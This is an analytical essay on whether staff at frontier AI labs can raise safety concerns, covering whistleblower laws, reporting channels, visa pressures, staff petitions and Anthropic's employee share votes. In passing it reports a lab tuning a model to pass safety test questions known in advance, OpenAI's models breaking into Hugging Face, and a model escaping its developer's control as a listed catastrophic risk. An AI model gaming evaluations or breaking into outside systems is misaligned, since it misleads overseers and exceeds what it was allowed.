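One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another thought their lab's measures to contain an AGI were inadequate, even though the lab believed one might arrive soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices said it was manipulating its safety tests, for example by tuning a model to pass questions known in advance. The report also said that many technical staff privately considered their labs' security too weak to stop a determined attacker.

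Many of these people feared that they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. A person could have this fear even with complete legal protection against dismissal. A researcher who expects the most dangerous decision to come in two years has a reason to stay quiet about a smaller problem today, and may find that reason just as convincing two years later.

The report is good evidence that some staff at leading labs had serious concerns, but it doesn't show how many. The figure of 200 includes people outside the labs, and the report doesn't name the speakers or their employers. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. People with no concerns had less reason to talk to Gladstone. The interviews also took place before OpenAI's exit terms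 became public and before most of Anthropic's growth.

The newer evidence is mostly individual statements and petitions, which count only people willing to give their names. For instance, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic colleague publicly backed Coxon. That is mildly encouraging, but a junior employee who disagreed with a particular release might have a very different experience.

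A lab could estimate more accurately how many staff hold back safety concerns without asking anyone to confess. In one version of a method called randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they have held back a concern in the past year. Those who get heads say yes, and those who get tails tell the truth, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. If 60% of staff say yes, about 50% of staff did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have probably held something back.

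The coin-toss survey works only if the group is fairly large and staff follow the instructions and believe the toss is secret. An outside organisation would be better placed to run it than a manager. Repeating it every year would show whether more staff stayed silent after a dismissal, which no existing survey of the labs can do.

### Reporting channels inside the labs

A reporting channel gives a worried employee somewhere to go besides their own manager. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline by June 2024 and later published its policy on raising concerns. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a poor score for "speak-up culture", but they based it on the company's safety framework alone.

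Anthropic promises more in its framework than OpenAI does, including a way to take complaints about the responsible executive to the board. This matters because employees are often objecting to a decision made by the same people who have the power to stop a release. But a board member who hears a complaint usually has to ask those executives for the facts, and few boards of fast-growing companies have their own technical staff.

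Even a good reporting channel covers only part of what safety staff do. Korbak didn't lose his job after filing a complaint on a hotline, and Aschenbrenner's alleged offence was asking outsiders to comment on a document. Much useful dissent is ordinary work, such as telling an evaluator which test result looks strange or writing a memo that makes a launch harder to justify. A promise not to punish people for "reports" may not protect any of this work.

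Workers at US nuclear plants can also take safety complaints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It stations its own inspectors at each plant, so a worker can talk to someone who understands the reactor and doesn't work for its owner. An AI evaluator with permanent access to a lab could do something similar, but only if the lab let staff speak to the evaluator without first asking whether each conversation was allowed.

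### What the law protects

Most private employers in the United States, including those in California, can dismiss someone for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. An employee who objects therefore needs a specific protection. Four matter most to lab staff:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate |
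| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities, and the public in some cases |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Lawbreaking, or danger to anyone's health or safety | Employers and regulators, and others under stricter conditions |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules | Supervisors, federal agencies and Congress |

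SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law most directly aimed at frontier labs. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

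Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell their directors and officers about the reports every quarter. If a fired employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That rule would help employees when the company gives a true but convenient reason for firing them.

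But SB 53's protection has large gaps. An engineer who trains models may see the same danger as a safety researcher but not have a job that qualifies. The law also doesn't list journalists or independent evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. Korbak and Balesni plausibly had qualifying jobs, but talking to METR would not by itself have been a protected disclosure.

European law covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU directive has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects those who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Britain isn't bound by the directive, but its older law has an advantage for staff in London, where Google DeepMind is based. It protects them if they report a likely danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule, provided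 they reasonably believe that disclosure is in the public interest.

Sarbanes-Oxley may protect an employee of a listed company who reports that the company has misled shareholders about a serious safety problem. The law helps least when the company has disclosed the danger honestly and decided to go ahead.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff nationwide who report lawbreaking or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Fired employees could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. New York City's council has considered giving whistleblowers part of the fines from AI companies that break the law. Similar rewards seem to encourage reports of health-care fraud, but a reward that depends on a fine would not help if the company has done nothing illegal.

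### When the dangerous thing is legal

Many of the decisions that worry lab staff are legal. A company can cut a test from six weeks to two, give a safety team fewer chips, or build a model whose reasoning people can't easily read. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI not to make its models less monitorable, but no general law in the United States forbids doing so.

At Boeing's factory in Renton, opening the door plug without creating a removal record broke a written procedure, so anyone who noticed could point to a rule. By contrast, a lab researcher who thinks two weeks of testing isn't enough has to argue that the danger is "specific and substantial", and a court may hear several respected experts say it isn't. Where no rule has been broken, laws that protect reports of danger help only if the employee is confident enough to make that argument.

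SB 53 partly closes the gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a lab's framework promises six weeks of testing and the lab stops after two, it has breached the act, and covered staff can report it. Precise promises therefore protect employees better than vague ones. Google DeepMind's removal of the named councils from its framework is a small example of how staff can lose this protection, because it is hard to prove that a company bypassed a body its framework doesn't name.

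This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lab can generally revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification before breaking the old version. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if it lacked adequate safety measures, an employee who disagreed could still object but could no longer accuse the company of breaking that pledge.

Legal remedies are also slow. A court might award a researcher money or their old job two years after a dismissal, when the lab has released several more generations of models. That prospect may deter a careful company from retaliating, but it won't bring a dismissed researcher back in time to influence the decision they objected to.

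### When losing the job can mean leaving the country

Losing the job is harder on an employee with an H-1B visa, who usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor or change status. Someone waiting for an employer-sponsored green card may also have to repeat parts of the application with a new company.

How much worse losing the job is for a foreign employee depends on how quickly they can find another. Suppose a well-known researcher has a 30% chance each week of getting a job with an employer who will sponsor their visa. The chance of still having no such job after 60 days is about 5%. If an accusation of mishandling confidential information cuts the weekly chance to 10%, that figure rises to about 40%. These invented figures illustrate why a vague public accusation can do more harm to a foreign employee than to a citizen with the same savings.

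Competition between the labs makes objecting less risky for researchers whom several companies want to hire, but it gives less protection to a junior tester with no public reputation. A lab could reduce the pressure by keeping a dismissed objector on the payroll while someone independent reviews the case. An objector on a work visa would then have more time to find a new sponsor, since the 60 days generally start after the last day of paid employment. The company would also have to explain its reasons to someone other than the manager who made the decision.

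## Can employees change company policy by acting together?

In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned and Sam Altman returned as chief executive. Within two days they had mostly won. They made up over 90% of the company, so OpenAI couldn't have fired them all, whereas it could fire three safety researchers in October 2026 and carry on with its work.

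Few other staff letters have had nearly as much support, and the number of signatures is a poor predictor of what a letter achieves.

| Letter | Demand | Addressed to | Share of staff who signed | Employer's attitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | Google's chief executive | About 4% of Alphabet | Defended the contract at first | Google let the contract expire and banned AI for weapons, then dropped the ban in 2025 |
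| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Board resigns, Altman returns | OpenAI's board | Over 90% | Board opposed it, most executives signed | Altman returned and most directors left |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Freedom to criticise AI companies and report risks | AI companies | Under 1% of OpenAI | OpenAI said it welcomed debate | Similar promises later appeared in some company policies and laws |
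| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Under 0.1% of Alphabet and under 1% of OpenAI in an early count | Altman said he shared the limits | OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI | US government | 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, 1.9% at Google DeepMind on the first day | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | The endorsements didn't commit either company to slow down |

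### How Google's staff ended a Pentagon contract

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Employees who found out wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by the time The New York Times published it in April 2018. About a dozen employees resigned.

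Google at first defended the work as non-offensive. In June it told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

The employees' demand was fairly cheap for Google to grant. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and Google's revenue was over $100 billion a year. However, internal emails suggested that Maven could lead to much larger deals. Google was also competing for AI researchers, many of whom disliked military work.

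But the staff didn't get everything they asked for. Google's principles still allowed other kinds of military work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

By then Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees, over twice as many as in spring 2018, so even if nobody had left, most of the staff had joined after the protest. This fits the view that growth erodes norms. However, Google also had stronger commercial reasons to want defence work by 2025, and it had laid off about 12,000 people two years earlier, which may have made the remaining staff less willing to protest.

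### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Time explains that the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this structure so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without the usual market incentives.

By Monday, employees were signing a letter that accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. According to Platformer, the new directors were more business-minded than the ones they replaced.

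Money was one possible motive. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and staff who hoped to sell shares would have lost a lot of money if it had collapsed.

The share sale can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and about 770 by November, so at least 395 had joined since February. If more than 700 people signed, fewer than 70 didn't, and at least 325 signatories had been there less than ten months. Most of them probably had little or nothing to sell yet, though they may have wanted to protect shares they expected to receive later.

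Staff also had non-financial reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board gave them hardly any explanation for firing him. An employee who cared only about safety could have thought that a sudden move to Microsoft would be worse than bringing him back. Some people may have signed because their colleagues did. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign, and that few wanted to work at Microsoft.

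The staff revolt at OpenAI is very strong evidence that employees can overturn a decision by the people who legally control a lab, but much weaker evidence that they could do so to make the lab safer. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so the staff didn't face opposition from the people who paid for the company's computing power. If employees demanded a six-month delay to a profitable model, those investors would probably oppose them.

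The employee revolt of November 2023 may have made OpenAI less safe. The board was independent of shareholders so that it could put the mission ahead of profit. After the revolt, a director who wanted to remove the chief executive over safety had to consider whether the staff would leave too. A more competent board would face the same problem, even if the employees were right about this one.

### Two letters with less behind them

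Seven months later, 13 people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Two came from Google DeepMind and eleven from OpenAI. Only four of the eleven still worked at OpenAI, and they all signed anonymously. OpenAI already had 770 employees the previous autumn, so these four were at most about 0.5% of its staff.

The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away people's equity for it.
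- To let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To support a culture of open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Kelsey Piper's reporting had led OpenAI to start removing its non-disparagement terms before the letter came out. Anthropic's later promises to staff who speak up and the reporting channels required by California's SB 53 resemble what the letter asked for, but the letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the scandal that prompted it. No leading lab is known to have fully accepted the fourth commitment, which would limit a company's power the most.

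Most of the signatories had already left, so they had little bargaining power. They could still influence lawmakers and reporters, and their demands were specific enough to copy into a policy or a bill. A small group with well-drafted demands may therefore achieve something even if the company isn't afraid of losing them.

The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared in February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept these uses by making each company fear that the other would give way first. They argued that this could work only if employees didn't know where their counterparts stood, and asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand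 together".

Axios counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the Thursday it appeared. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees, so Google's signatories were about 0.08% of its staff. OpenAI's were about 0.9% if the company had around 4,500 people, the figure the Financial Times reported the next month.

The next day OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics thought the wording was too weak, and within days OpenAI made the surveillance limits more explicit.

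OpenAI's staff got some of the limits they wanted, at least on paper, but the companies didn't refuse together. The letter's effect on those limits is unclear because Altman had already told employees that he shared Anthropic's position, and he was also facing criticism from customers and the press. An early count of signatures doesn't show how much each of these pressures mattered, and the most influential objections may have come from senior researchers who spoke to him directly.

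### A petition that the bosses signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on 28 July, days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It warned that AI systems that automate AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control them. Because competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

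Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and several of the company's other founders signed the statement. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

Most signatories at these two companies, then, weren't dissenting, because the petition didn't criticise their employer or ask it to do anything that would cost money. Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and those who thought the petition was a mistake may have found it harder to say so.

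Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself, with someone neutral to check that every company was obeying the same rules.

The signatories disagreed about how far to go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague, Vie McCoy, signed but said they were "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the petition was "softpedaling" the danger. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous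 but thought this was deliberate and correct, since a blunter text would have had fewer signatures.

Anyone organising a letter faces this trade-off. A vague statement can attract a thousand people and several executives, but the companies can then endorse it without changing anything. OpenAI also signed a rival letter that month. Willison (2026) describes that letter in *Open letters about AI development* as an argument against limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the pace of AI development would be harder to control in a world with many powerful open models.

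Three months later, Anthropic still treated pacing as a job for the whole industry. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down alone. This is consistent with the petition, which argued that no company could slow down alone, so the petition gave employees no promise they could accuse Anthropic of breaking.

### What the signature counts show

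On the evening of the first day, Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and compared them with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | People on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

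The LinkedIn totals are doubtful because they can include contractors and former staff. With lower headcounts, Anthropic's share would be about 11% and OpenAI's could be as high as 7.8%. Anthropic's lead may therefore have been much smaller than three to one.

Another problem is that Google's figure divides 199 signatories by Google DeepMind's headcount, though some of them may never have worked there. This overstates the lab's share. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), gives most of these signatories' employer only as "Google", and at least one worked for Google Cloud. Dividing by Alphabet's whole workforce gives about 0.1%, which is no more useful because most Google employees don't build AI models.

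The signature counts are better but not exact. Trask got them by searching the petition's web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name also appears in their job title or comment. The list that akrolsmir saved the same day has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. It also includes a consultant to Anthropic and an executive of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit separate from the company. These differences change the shares by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

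The saved list had 1,134 names, the petition's page later showed 1,171, and thezvi reported 1,224 the day after the launch. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. If Anthropic's staff still made up 47% of the signatories, as they did on the saved list, about 620 of them had signed by then, or 11% of the employees LinkedIn lists for the company.

The share of employees who signed is weak evidence of how many agree with the statement, because signers also had to hear about the petition and be willing to add their names. If 60% of the staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, Anthropic's 9.8% would mean that about one in six supporters signed, and OpenAI's 3.3% would mean about one in 18. That difference could arise if the organisers had more friends at Anthropic. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4% of the best-known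 researchers signed.

Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic that September, signed the petition, as did Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired in October. Executives signed it too, so a signature is very weak evidence of whether someone would oppose their own employer.

Even with the bosses' support, 267 of the 1,134 people on the saved list (24%) signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, particularly at companies that hadn't endorsed the petition. Others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online or trouble with a future employer. Comparing the share of anonymous signatures at each company before and after it endorsed the petition would help separate these reasons.

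### When acting together works

A company facing a demand from its staff has to compare the cost of granting it with the cost of the departures it expects if it refuses. Suppose 3,000 employees sign a letter against a contract that would earn $10 million in profit. If the company expects 1% of them to quit, and each costs $500,000 to replace, refusing would cost $15 million, so it does better to drop the contract.

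Suppose the staff want to delay a model, and the delay would cost the company $1 billion. If losing each employee costs $500,000, 2,000 people would have to leave before refusing cost the company as much as the delay. But 20 people would be enough if losing each of them cost $50 million, for example because nobody else could keep a large training run on schedule. A letter from 20 such researchers could therefore have more influence than one from 1,000 people whom the company can easily replace.

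Collective action is strongest while the work depends on people with scarce skills, and it may weaken as AI takes over more of that work. Rapid growth can also weaken it. At OpenAI in 2023, organisers could reach most of the 770 staff in a weekend. In a lab of 8,000, 700 signatures would be less than 9% of staff, and many newcomers would barely know the people asking them to sign.

The threat to leave also has to be believable. In 2023 Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go together, so each of them could sign the letter without expecting to be unemployed. Few of them wanted to go, but that didn't matter much as long as the board thought they might. Competition between labs now lets well-known researchers make a similar threat. This can be awkward for those who care about safety, because they may have to say they'll join a company they consider less careful.

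Finally, the company has to be able to grant the demand. Google could let a contract expire, and OpenAI's board could reinstate Sam Altman in a day. No single lab can create an international system for pacing AI, so employees couldn't sensibly threaten to quit unless their lab created one. They could instead demand a step toward such a system, such as a minimum testing period or permanent access for outside evaluators.

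Employee protest may be less effective when these conditions are less favourable, as they were in a later dispute at Google. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. The contract was worth much more than Maven, far fewer people took part, and technology companies had recently laid off many workers. The form of protest also differed, and Google said it had fired people for disrupting the office. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences mattered most.

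US labour law generally forbids companies from punishing employees for acting together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. This protection doesn't cover supervisors, which could exclude many senior researchers. A letter about military customers or the pace of AI may also have too little to do with working conditions to be protected.

### Getting enough people to go first

Even if most employees agree on a demand, they may each wait for others to sign. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this problem in 1978 with a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are taking part. But if the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, the riot stops after a single person,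 even though the two crowds have almost identical opinions.

The same could happen with a letter. It may stop at five names in a company where almost everyone would have signed if a sixth person had been a little braver. A letter with 700 names may include hundreds of people who would never have objected by themselves. This is another reason not to treat the 2023 letter as a measure of how strongly each employee felt.

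Executives can start collective action by signing a statement themselves, which makes it safe for others to join. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people learn both what others think and that everyone else has learned it too. Staff who want to oppose their executives need another way to start. They could ask a trusted outsider to collect signatures in secret and publish them only if, say, 300 people sign, so that nobody risks being one of only a few names.

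### Votes for Anthropic's employees

Anthropic has given its staff a formal but narrow vote. When the company listed in November 2026, it created five classes of shares, including Class E for employees other than the seven co-founders. Class E shares have no financial value and carry votes on only a few matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises as "specified protections".

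When these votes could matter depends partly on who chooses the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1% of that vote.

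On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders would need employees' votes to overrule the trust, and employees can't overrule it by themselves. Staff could therefore help remove a check on the company's leaders, or keep it in place by refusing their support.

The idea of overruling the trust predates the listing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such power in the company's charter at the time and guessed that it was in the trust's agreement, which isn't public (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). If Mowshowitz is right, the new arrangement gives employees some of the influence that investors might otherwise have had. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside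 investors, hold shares without a general vote.

Employees may also have some influence through ordinary (Class A) shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if a majority of the founders can't agree how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, who would include any staff who own those shares. The founders' share disappears if there are fewer than three founders in the company that holds it for a period of 90 days.

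None of this lets employees stop a model's release. Popular AI points out that even the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors. An engineer who thinks a test was too short still has to persuade a manager, use a reporting channel or organise a letter.

The vote could improve safety if the founders tried to weaken the trust under pressure from investors and the staff refused, but it could reduce safety if the trust's directors delayed a dangerous model and the founders asked the staff to help overrule them. The second case would resemble OpenAI in November 2023, when a popular chief executive and most of his employees defeated a board that didn't answer to shareholders.

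At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so most of the people able to cast these votes would be recent hires. Most employees also hold shares that would probably lose value if the directors delayed a profitable model, so in a vote on such a delay they would be deciding about their own wealth as well as safety.
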